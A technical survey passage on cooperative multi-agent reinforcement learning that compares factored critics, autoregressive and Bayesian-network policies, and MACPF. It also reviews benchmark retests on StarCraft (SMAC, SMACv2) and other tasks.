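Independent agents earn an expected reward of 1 only if one always plays action 1 and the other always plays action 2. They can reach either optimum, but they cannot switch between the two at random. A joint policy that plays (1, 2) half the time and (2, 1) the other half also earns 1. Under that policy, each agent plays action 1 half the time, but independent agents with the same probabilities earn only 0.5.

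### What the critic can represent

Fu and colleagues prove that no critic that satisfies IGM can represent these payoffs exactly. If an agent's utility is higher for one of its actions, every joint action with the highest value must include that action, which rules out one of the two optima. If each agent's utility is the same for both of its actions, IGM requires the critic to assign all four joint actions the same value.

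For the most flexible critics, this result depends on the exact tie. If the payoff for (2, 1) were 0.999 instead of 1, the game would satisfy IGM, so QPLEX could fit the true payoffs as closely as its training allows. Sums and monotonic mixing networks are more limited. If all four joint actions are equally common, the best-fitting sum is 0.5 for every joint action. A best-fitting monotonic function can assign 1 to (1, 2), but it then assigns 1/3 to each of the other three joint actions.

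Even so, the greedy joint action can be optimal when some of the critic's values are wrong. When Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX with mostly greedy actions, all three learned a value near 1 for one of the optimal joint actions. In VDN, for example, if the team usually plays (1, 2) and one agent occasionally deviates, the summed value becomes 1 for (1, 2) and 0 for (1, 1) and (2, 2). The sum for (2, 1) must then be −1, although the true payoff is 1. The greedy choice is still optimal. The paper's main text concludes that value decomposition fundamentally fails to converge on this game, which is too strong given the results in its appendix.

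A better critic does not remove the policy's limit. A monolithic critic or a nonmonotonic mixing network can learn all four payoffs exactly, but independent agents that mix evenly still earn 0.5.

### Policy gradients with and without shared parameters

The gradient is zero under uniform play, as at the junction, but this is a saddle point. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, q falls, which makes p rise, and the agents end up at (1, 2). Sampling noise can break an exact tie in the same way. Fu and colleagues prove that agents with separate policies can learn an optimal joint policy through stochastic gradient steps.

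Many implementations train one policy network for all agents. If its input doesn't distinguish between the agents, p and q are equal and the reward is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.5. The saddle point is then the best the team can do, however accurate the critic is. This limit comes from sharing parameters, not from acting independently, and adding each agent's index to the input removes it.

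Fu and colleagues also tested a longer version of the game, called Bridge, in which two agents must swap sides across a bridge too narrow for them to pass each other. One has to wait, and both receive penalties for their distance from their goals. These are the average rewards over three runs:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared network | −0.64 |
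| Policy gradient, shared network with agent index | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 |
| Best possible | −0.48 |

The shared network does fairly well without the index, probably because its agents can act at random until their positions differ and then respond to the difference.

In StarCraft, adding the index raised the median win rate from 35.3% to 89.1% on 5m_vs_6m and from 79.9% to 88.3% on 6h_vs_8z, but made little difference on MMM2. Separate networks won only 11.4% of games on 6h_vs_8z and 13.0% on MMM2. Fu and colleagues attribute these low win rates to their larger number of parameters. Each network also learns from only one agent's data.

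### Entropy bonuses

Maximum-entropy methods reward the team for randomizing, and in this game the optimal joint policy gives (1, 2) and (2, 1) equal probability at every temperature. In the payoff game, the optimal policy became a product policy as the temperature went to zero, but here it approaches an even mixture of the two optima, so IGO fails even in the limit.

How much reward independence costs depends on the temperature α. The best product policy has q = 1 − p, where p satisfies

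log( p/(1 − p) ) = (2p − 1)/α.

For α of 0.5 or more, the only solution is p = 1/2. Below 0.5, the agents do better by leaning towards one of the optima:

| Temperature | Average reward, best joint policy | Average reward, best product policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

At low temperatures, independent agents lose some of the entropy bonus but hardly any reward. At higher temperatures, they miscoordinate because the entropy bonus they gain outweighs the reward they lose.

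Wang, Ye and Lu give a larger example, in which two agents jointly control a point that has four equally good goals and moves only if both agents choose the same direction. A central controller learned to visit all four goals, while FOP learned nothing useful. Independent agents could still have agreed on one goal, so the limits of product policies explain why FOP did not cover all four, but not why it failed to reach any.

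### When independence costs nothing

In a fully observed task with one shared reward, each state has a best joint action. A policy that always plays that action is optimal, and the agents can carry it out independently because it is deterministic. *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) therefore notes that restricting a team to product policies does not lower the best achievable return.

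Correlating the agents' actions alone does not raise the best expected return they can achieve, even under partial observability. If the agents use a shared random number to pick one of several joint policies, their expected return is an average over those policies, so always using the best one is at least as good.

Seeing a teammate's action can still help an agent, because the action can reveal what the teammate observed. Suppose agent 1 sees the result of a coin toss, agent 2 does not, and the team earns 1 if both name the correct side. Independent agents can earn at most 0.5 on average, but they can earn 1 if agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before making its own. In partially observable tasks, a method that shares actions may therefore do better because the actions convey information between agents, not because the method correlates their choices.

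Even when an optimal product policy exists, learning may not find it, as the payoff game shows. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) proves that the decentralised structure can trap gradient descent in local optima in both policy gradient and value-decomposition methods. To address this, it transforms the team's task so that a single-agent method can solve it, then distils the solution into decentralised policies.

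### Choosing actions in turn

The chain rule of probability can express any joint policy as a series of individual choices. Fu and colleagues use it for an autoregressive policy, in which the agents choose in some order and each sees the earlier choices:

π(a | o) = π_1(a_1 | o_1) · π_2(a_2 | o_2, a_1) · … · π_n(a_n | o_n, a_1, …, a_{n−1}).

Each agent still outputs probabilities only for its own actions, so the size of its output does not grow with the number of joint actions. In the XOR game, agent 1 can choose an action at random and agent 2 can take the other one.

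Their permutation game extends this to n agents with n actions each, who earn 1 only if all their actions differ. An optimal product policy must be deterministic. If one agent mixed between two actions, the other n − 1 agents would have to avoid both and share the remaining n − 2, so two would choose the same action. An optimal product policy therefore has zero entropy, while an optimal autoregressive policy can have entropy log(n!) by playing all permutations equally often. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn the reward. The trained autoregressive policy used all 24, whereas separate policies always settled on one.

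In Bridge, the autoregressive policy learned both ways of crossing. Its entropy at the point where the agents meet was 0.74, compared with 0.01 for separate policies. Without an extra training step that applies the policy gradient to the first agent's choice, then to the first two agents' choices together, and so on, the autoregressive policy's entropy was only 0.02.

More variety did not increase reward much. Fu and colleagues added autoregressive policies to HAPPO and tested both versions on six football scenarios. The autoregressive version was better or about equal on five, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On the hard counterattack scenario, its median win rate was 16.7%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary HAPPO.

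Agents that chose their actions in sequence, each seeing the earlier choices, found tactics that the independent policies never did. In one StarCraft battle, two marines stood still and took turns shooting, so their enemy kept turning from one to the other and never reached either. However, this method requires every agent to send its action to all later agents before they can act. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that learning is slower, particularly with many agents.

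### MACPF: dependent in training, independent in execution

Multi-agent conditional policy factorisation (MACPF), the successor to FOP by Wang, Ye and Lu, uses the chain rule during training but still produces policies that can act alone. Its training policy is

π_dep(a | s) = Π_i π_i(a_i | s, a_{<i}),

where a_{<i} holds the actions of the agents before agent i. The same dependence enters the critic:

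Q_tot(s, a) = Σ_i (α/α_i) · [ Q_i(s, a_{<i}, a_i) − V_i(s, a_{<i}) ] + V_tot(s).

This factorisation, unlike FOP's, can represent any joint value. Wang, Ye and Lu prove that repeated exact updates converge to the optimal joint policy for the entropy-regularised objective, given full observability and finitely many actions.

Each agent also has an independent policy. The dependent policy adds a learned correction to the independent policy's outputs before they become probabilities. The dependent utilities likewise add a learned correction to the independent ones. The dependent policy generates all the training data, and the independent policy learns from that data with its own critic and actor losses. At execution, the agents drop the corrections and act independently.

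A second theorem states that for every dependent policy, some independent policy has the same value in every state. This holds for ordinary returns, but it does not show that training will find such a policy. In the XOR game, for example, suppose the dependent policy plays (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally often, with occasional mistakes split evenly between (1, 1) and (2, 2). MACPF's mixing network is a weighted sum, and the best-fitting sum for this data gives each agent equal utilities for both actions. The independent policies would then choose at random and earn 0.5. Avoiding this requires breaking the tie between the two optima, which the losses do not guarantee.

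Wang, Ye and Lu tested a game with four actions per agent and two optimal joint actions, running each method five times. MACPF's dependent policy learned both optima, and its independent policy reached an optimum in every run. QPLEX reached one in 60% of runs, FOP in 40% and QTRAN in 20%, while QMIX and MAPPO never did. Unequal payoffs elsewhere in the game or chance differences early in training may have broken the tie between the two optima.

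The StarCraft results after 2 million steps include these average win rates, in per cent:

| Map | MACPF | FOP | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 91.9 | 57.1 | 91.6 | 85.0 |
| MMM2 | 78.8 | 50.6 | 70.9 | 67.9 |
| corridor | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| 10m_vs_11m, reduced sight | 88.8 | 38.4 | 70.2 | 51.4 |

In the last row, the agents can't see as far and get no information about their allies. MACPF did worse without the dependent policy on all four maps where Wang, Ye and Lu tested this, so the dependence helps. But on the four maps where they tracked both policies, the independent policy performed as well as the dependent one throughout training. The benefit therefore seems to come from better learning, perhaps through better-coordinated exploration, and not from correlated actions during play.

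MACPF needs no communication at execution. During training, the agents must choose one after another, so the time per step grows with team size.

### Bayesian-network policies

A team may not need every agent to see all earlier choices. Chen and Zhang describe who sees whose action with a Bayesian network, a directed graph without cycles:

π(a | s) = Π_i π_i(a_i | s, a_{P(i)}),

where P(i) is the set of agent i's parents, whose actions it sees before choosing. With no edges, this is a product policy. With all n(n − 1)/2 possible edges, it can represent any joint policy.

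Suppose a fixed graph, without cycles, determines which other agents' actions each agent sees before choosing its own. With full observability and separate parameters for every situation, if exact policy gradients make the policies converge, their limit is provably a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is optimal if the graph has all possible edges and every combination of actions an agent can see keeps occurring.

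The payoff game shows why both conditions matter. Suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's action and both agents start with uniform policies. At first A has a lower expected payoff for agent 1, so agent 1 starts to play it less often. But agent 2 can learn a separate reply to A, and replying with A earns 20 more than replying with B or C. With exact gradients, A becomes the better choice for agent 1 when its probability of playing A has fallen only from 0.33 to 0.32, and the agents then move towards (A, A). If agent 1 had already stopped playing A, agent 2 would never have learned that reply.

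In Chen and Zhang's experiments with exact gradients, the full graph beat product policies on a small coordination game but did not reach the optimum, because some combinations of parent actions died out.

For larger tasks, a trained network chooses the graph from the agents' observations. In Aloha, ten agents represent islands on a grid and decide when to send messages. Each success brings a reward of 0.1, and a collision between neighbours brings a penalty of 10. The learned graph did about as well as the full graph, and both beat independent policies. However, the agents with graphs also shared their observations in this task, so the gain may not come from seeing each other's actions.

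In StarCraft, the edges were gradually removed during training, so the final agents acted independently. On 6h_vs_8z and MMM2, these agents did better than agents trained independently from the start. On 6h_vs_8z, performance fell almost to the level of the independently trained agents as the edges disappeared, but then recovered. As with MACPF, dependence during training helped even though the agents did not use it at execution.

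Later work added convergence rates. *Convergence Rates of Bayesian Network Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero, so every combination of parent actions remains possible. If the Bayesian network has all possible edges, the policy gets arbitrarily close to optimal in a finite number of steps, but the bound on that number includes a factor of 2^n.

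The bound in *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also becomes very large for dense graphs. Natural policy gradients rescale each update to account for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. After K updates, the average distance from a Nash equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/K. But the bound also contains the factor

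1/ν^κ,

where ν is the smallest action probability and κ is the largest number of parents that any agent has. If ν = 0.1 and ten agents use the full graph, this factor is a billion. A sparse graph keeps it small, but then the guarantee covers only a Nash equilibrium, which can be far from optimal. If each agent sees only its own part of the state, the bound gains a further term that more training does not remove.

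Dividing the team into subteams is a compromise. In *Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), agents in the same subteam have all possible edges between them, and different subteams have none. If the rewards and state transitions split almost exactly into one part per subteam, policy gradients come within

ε + 2K · ( e_r/(1 − γ) + γ · |S| · e_P/(1 − γ)² )

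of the optimal return. Here K is the number of subteams, |S| the number of states, and e_r and e_P the largest errors in splitting the rewards and transitions. More training can make ε as small as desired, but it does not reduce the other term.

Chen, Ye and colleagues form subteams by repeatedly merging groups of agents that are close together until they reach a limit on the number of edges. In a task where 15 predators chase prey, their method used at most 50 of the 105 possible edges and performed best. The full graph performed worse than even independent policies, and worst overall, although it can represent everything the others can.

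## Comparing the families under equal conditions

The DOP, FACMAC and FOP papers each report that their method beat earlier ones on SMAC, but their results conflict. DOP outperforms QMIX in the DOP paper but does worse than QMIX in the FACMAC paper. FOP did well in its own paper but won no games on three maps in the HASAC paper. People who propose a method have the most reason to tune it well, so studies that test other people's methods or keep the training setup fixed give better evidence on factoring.

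### Two retests on StarCraft

Jian Hu, Siyang Jiang and colleagues pointed out the conflict over DOP in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and retested eight existing methods. They tuned each method on two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and used the resulting settings on the other maps. They trained each method five times, for 10 million steps per run, with eight games in parallel.

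They also added their own method, RIIT. Its critic is a monotonic mixing network, and its actors follow a gradient through that network, as in FACMAC. The actors feed it action probabilities, as in LICA. The critic trains on old and fresh episodes, while the actors use only fresh ones.

A second retest came from Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They compared QMIX with MAPPO, which has a central state-value critic without per-agent parts. They gave both methods equally large searches over settings, up to 10 million steps and six training runs. These are the median win rates from the two studies, in per cent, with averages over the nine maps added:

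| Map | MAPPO (Yu) | QMIX (Yu) | QMIX (Hu) | RIIT (Hu) | VDAC-mix (Hu) | DOP (Hu) | LICA (Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 84 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 97 | 92 | 100 | 95 | 75 | 96 | 48 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 3 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 89 | 76 | 90 | 67 | 9 | 63 | 53 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84 | 83 | 75 | 75 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 100 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
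| 6h_vs_8z | 88 | 9 | 84 | 19 | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| MMM2 | 91 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 3 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 39 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 94 | 74 | 94 | 83 | 64 | 38 | 24 |

The two sets of QMIX results differ by about 21 points on average, more than the gap between QMIX and RIIT in Hu and colleagues' test. Tuning matters a great deal, though part of the difference may come from the game version. Hu and colleagues used StarCraft version 4.10 and warn that their numbers are not comparable with older ones from version 4.6.

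No actor-critic in Hu and colleagues' retest matched QMIX overall. VDN, whose critic is a plain sum, averaged 90% on these maps, so a more flexible mixing network added little. The low scores for DOP and LICA call for some caution. Hu and colleagues had to add an entropy bonus to DOP to stop it from collapsing, and DOP's designers had tested it on other maps, such as MMM and so_many_baneling. For LICA, Hu and colleagues cut the critic from 29.7 million parameters to 389,000 and trained for 10 million steps, whereas LICA's published results used 64 million steps.

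MAPPO did as well as the better-tuned QMIX without any factoring. IPPO, which uses neither factoring nor central information, averaged 89% on the same maps in Yu and colleagues' study. These results undermine an argument for factored critics based on COMA, which has an unfactored critic and lost badly to QMIX. MAPPO's critic is also unfactored, so the lack of factoring is not enough to explain COMA's loss. MAPPO's performance depended heavily on normalising the critic's targets, giving the critic both global and agent-specific features, and limiting how often it reused each batch of data. Splitting each batch into four smaller ones made MAPPO fail on every map that Yu and colleagues selected for that test.

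Outside StarCraft, the results depended on the task. MAPPO and QMIX performed very similarly on three cooperative particle tasks, but after equal training on six football scenarios, MAPPO scored in 66 to 95% of attempts and QMIX in 3 to 16%. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards but their own, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points with five players, compared with 21.3 for VDN and 20.8 for IPPO. Central information therefore helped in Hanabi, though it made little difference on most StarCraft maps.

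### Does monotonicity help?

RIIT and VDAC-mix don't need a monotonic critic because their actors choose the actions, so Hu and colleagues could remove the absolute value that keeps the mixing weights non-negative and leave everything else unchanged. RIIT did significantly better with this constraint than without it on StarCraft and on a continuous predator-prey task, and VDAC-mix learned from fewer samples with it on StarCraft. This fits the FACMAC results, where the nonmonotonic version did worse on the harder maps.

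They attribute the benefit to a smaller search space. If each of N mixing weights can take only half its former range, the space of possible networks shrinks by a factor of 2^N. However, training does not search that space evenly, so this factor is a poor guide to how much faster gradient descent should be. In VDAC-mix, the state-dependent offset can represent any state value with or without the constraint, so the constraint must help by changing how training proceeds.

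Hu and colleagues also argue that StarCraft suits monotonic critics because its reward comes mostly from damage, which is easy to divide among the agents. This is plausible as a rough description, but even if rewards are additive across agents, action values may not be. If two marines shoot an enemy that one shot would kill, the second shot is wasted, so the value of shooting depends on what the other marine does.

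Their test of QMIX on a version of the payoff game shows that its success depends heavily on the reward. QMIX failed when (A, A) gave a reward of 12 and only one agent choosing A gave −12. When they reduced the penalty to 0.5, QMIX found (A, A). The smaller penalty gives A an average payoff of 3.67 with a random teammate, compared with −0.17 for each of the other actions, which removes the relative overgeneralisation.

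### Differences that have nothing to do with factoring

Hu and colleagues changed QMIX's settings one at a time to see how much each mattered:

| Change to QMIX | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|
| Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp | 100 points on corridor |
| Random exploration fades over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 | 38 points on 6h_vs_8z, 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z |
| Network layers of 256 units instead of 64 | 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z |

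These gains are as large as many published differences between methods. They also cast doubt on VDAC-mix's 71-point lead over QMIX on 3s5z, which Su and colleagues measured with eight parallel games. Hu and colleagues found that using Adam fixes QMIX's problems with parallel training. Even with RMSProp and eight parallel games, their QMIX reached 100% on 3s5z when trained on batches of 128 episodes.

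Running more games in parallel also reduces the number of updates a method makes in a fixed number of steps. Collecting eight games before each update, instead of one, allows an eighth as many updates. Hu and colleagues confirmed that QMIX did better with fewer parallel games, although training then took longer and was less stable.

The methods also differ in the length of their returns. Yuyang Zhou (2022), in *Value Decomposition based on the Actor-Critic framework for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticises the designers of factored actor-critics for giving their own methods multi-step returns while training the competing methods on one-step targets. Multi-step returns help QMIX too. Hu and colleagues used λ = 0.6 for most methods, but λ = 0.9 hurt QMIX because the targets became too noisy.

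A replay buffer lets a method learn more from each environment step, but old data can harm training. QMIX was more stable with 5,000 stored episodes than with 20,000. DOP, FACMAC and RIIT reuse old episodes and VDAC does not, so comparing them at equal numbers of environment steps partly measures the value of replay.

The ranking of methods can also depend on how long they are trained. On MMM2, Yu and colleagues measured a win rate of 52% for MAPPO when it was trained for as many steps as RODE, a Q-learning method with learned roles, and 91% after longer training. The FACMAC paper reports some of its StarCraft results at 2 million steps, which favours methods that learn quickly.

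Parameter sharing can matter even more. Yu and colleagues trained one network for all similar agents. Fu and colleagues found that agents with separate networks won few games on 6h_vs_8z, while agents with a shared network won most. We would therefore learn little about the critics from a comparison in which only one method shares its network.

Test results can also depend on how agents choose their actions. QMIX agents take the action with the highest estimated value, but agents with stochastic policies can either sample or, as in DOP's published tests, take their most probable action. If ten agents each give their most probable action a probability of 0.95 and sample independently, all ten take their most probable action on only about 60% of steps. Sampling can therefore make a good policy look much worse than it would with greedy play.

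Small numbers of runs make these comparisons harder to judge. MAPPO's standard deviation on 3s5z_vs_3s6z was 34 points across six runs, so an average over three runs would have a standard error of about 20 points.

### One implementation for eight methods

Zhou's master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh controls for many of these differences. It builds on EPyMARL, a codebase that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues released in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). That paper compared independent learners, central policy gradients and value decomposition. Zhou added VDAC-sum, VDAC-mix and two versions of FACMAC. All eight methods used Adam, layers of 128 units and five-step returns, with five training runs each.

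The main tasks come from level-based foraging, in which agents on a 15 × 15 grid have 50 steps to collect food. Each agent and each item has a level, and agents can collect an item only if their levels add up to at least its own. These are the normalised returns, taking the best of 400 evaluations during training:

| Method | 3 agents, 5 items | 5 agents, 5 items | 5 agents, 20 items | 8 agents, 10 items | 15 agents, 15 items |
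|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C (central state value) | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| VDAC-sum | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| VDAC-mix | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| MADDPG | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| FACMAC | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| FACMAC with a sum | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| VDN | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| QMIX | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

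Zhou built both versions of VDAC from the actor-critic MAA2C, so comparing them with MAA2C isolates the effect of factoring the state value fairly well. Factoring hurt performance on the two smallest tasks and helped on the other three. Zhou concludes that factoring suits large teams, but team size cannot be the whole explanation, because with five agents MAA2C led with 5 items and VDAC-sum led with 20. Zhou also suggests that a factored critic needs frequent rewards to learn how to divide the value, which fits this reversal better.

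Zhou attributes VDAC's gains to each actor learning from its own part of the value. However, the dissertation's update gives every actor the same advantage, computed from V_tot, so the benefit must again be indirect. VDAC-sum also beat VDAC-mix on every foraging task, although VDAC-mix did better in StarCraft.

Factoring the critic made almost no difference to the deterministic methods. FACMAC's returns were close to MADDPG's on every task and lower with eight agents. Zhou blames the Gumbel-Softmax approximation for limiting both methods on discrete actions, and expects FACMAC to do better with continuous ones.

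Comparisons across the groups are less reliable. The dissertation reports 20 million training steps for methods that reuse old data and 2 million for those that don't. These figures are probably swapped, since the stated aim was to be fair to methods that learn less from each sample. Either way, VDAC and FACMAC trained on different amounts of data. On three particle tasks, MAA2C had the highest returns of all eight methods, although VDAC-sum came closer to it on two of them.

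### Why SMACv2 replaced SMAC

Equal settings don't help much if agents can score as well on the benchmark with a memorised routine as with good coordination. Ellis and colleagues tested this by training MAPPO and QMIX agents that could see only their own index and the current time step. On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, the MAPPO version did as well as agents with normal observations. On 2c_vs_64zg, it learned nothing, but the QMIX version did well. Neither learned a good policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

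Ellis and colleagues also had a network predict QMIX's team values from the time step alone, without any observations or state features. Its error was below 10% on all but two of the maps tested. SMAC battles begin the same way each time and vary little afterwards, so a team can often win by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. This matters for the earlier SMAC comparisons, where VDAC-mix stood out on 2s3z and 3s5z, and FACMAC learned faster than QMIX on maps including bane_vs_bane.

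SMACv2 randomises teams and starting positions, so agents can no longer rely on a memorised sequence of actions, and a critic has to value many different team compositions. It also makes the units' sight and attack ranges more varied. In an optional harder version, only the first agent to spot an enemy is certain to see it when it comes into range, so the others may have to infer from that agent's behaviour where to attack.

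SMACv2 keeps the game's built-in opponent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *StarCraft+* that agents can learn to exploit a fixed opponent and then do badly against others. In their SC2BA environment, a learning algorithm controls each side. Teams can face a single algorithm, which may keep learning during the contest, or a mixture of several trained ones. Win rates then depend on the opponents as well as the method, so results are comparable only when methods face the same set of opponents.

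### What newer studies add

Many broad benchmarks leave out factored actor-critics. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) covers eleven methods but no factored actor-critics. QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS (a Q-learning method that encourages agents to behave differently from one another) were the most consistent. QMIX failed completely on a warehouse benchmark and many foraging tasks.

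Zhao and Xie made a closer comparison by testing PPO-Mix, a version of PPO with a mixing network, alongside MAPPO. Both did well on two SMACv2 tasks, but Zhao and Xie's own method, MACA, significantly outperformed them. MACA gives agents separate advantages without a factored critic, so these results don't suggest that factoring is necessary on SMACv2.

FOP's decline in large SMACv2 teams is just as clear when it is compared with MAPPO. In the ME-IGM paper by Chen and colleagues, FOP narrowly beat MAPPO in Terran battles with five units a side, but with twenty it won 0.2% of battles while MAPPO won 53%. The MAPPO figures come from another paper, but a gap of more than 50 points is hard to attribute to differences in setup alone.

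Even the same code can give conflicting results. When Wang, Deng and Ren tested MCEM-NCD, they took RIIT from PyMARL2, Hu and colleagues' codebase. They report that all the older methods struggled on corridor and MMM2, where RIIT had won 100% of games in the 2021 retest. They used only three runs per method, and their training may have been shorter.

Flavin and Sen ran the broadest recent test, covering 220 combinations of algorithm, factorisation, action type and task, with five runs each. Factored critics clearly improved PPO with discrete actions but made little difference with continuous ones. Most of the tasks have a single controller that sees the full state, so they test factoring without the difficulties of partial observability.

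### Cost as teams and action sets grow

Once training ends, the methods that act independently cost about the same to run. Each agent needs only its own policy or utility network, whatever critic trained it. Training costs differ more, mainly because some methods need to average over joint actions. With n agents and |A| actions each, the critics compare as follows:

| Critic | Work to evaluate one situation | Exact average over joint actions |
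|---|---|---|
| Factored state value (VDAC) | n local values and a sum or mixing network | Not needed |
| Linear action value (DOP, mSAC) | n utilities and a weighted sum | n × \|A\| terms |
| Nonlinear mixing network (FACMAC, MCEM-NCD) | n utilities and a mixing network | Up to \|A\|^n terms |
| Monolithic action value (MADDPG, HASAC) | One network whose input grows with the team | Up to \|A\|^n terms |

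FACMAC and MCEM-NCD avoid the problem listed in the last column by using one joint action from the current policies in each target. MCEM-NCD's sampled targets are noisier than DOP's exact average, and each of its actor updates requires evaluating a batch of joint actions. VDAC requires little computation even when agents have many actions, because only the actors' output layers grow with the action set.

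A critic's size depends on its design as well as its family. On 6h_vs_8z, Hu and colleagues count 41,000 parameters for QMIX's mixing network, 69,000 for RIIT's critic and 122,000 for DOP's. LICA's original critic has 29.7 million. It takes every agent's full action vector as input, so its hypernetwork must generate weights for each action of each agent.

A policy that chooses joint actions directly quickly becomes too large to store as agents are added. With ten agents, ten actions each and a last hidden layer of 64 units, it needs 640 billion output weights, while separate outputs for each agent need 6,400 in total. For small action sets, however, Flavin and Sen point out that one large output layer can run faster on a graphics processor than several small networks that must wait for one another.

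Autoregressive policies also have the main drawback that agents must wait for one another, though in MACPF this happens only during training. HASAC's agents can act at the same time, but HASAC updates their policies one after another, which also becomes slower as the team grows.

The number of environment steps is a poor guide to total training time. Hu and colleagues collected 10 million steps in under nine hours on a desktop computer by running eight games in parallel. When simulation is this fast, VDAC or MAPPO can make up for discarding old episodes by collecting more. On physical robots, where each step takes real time, the replay buffers of DOP and FACMAC are much more useful.
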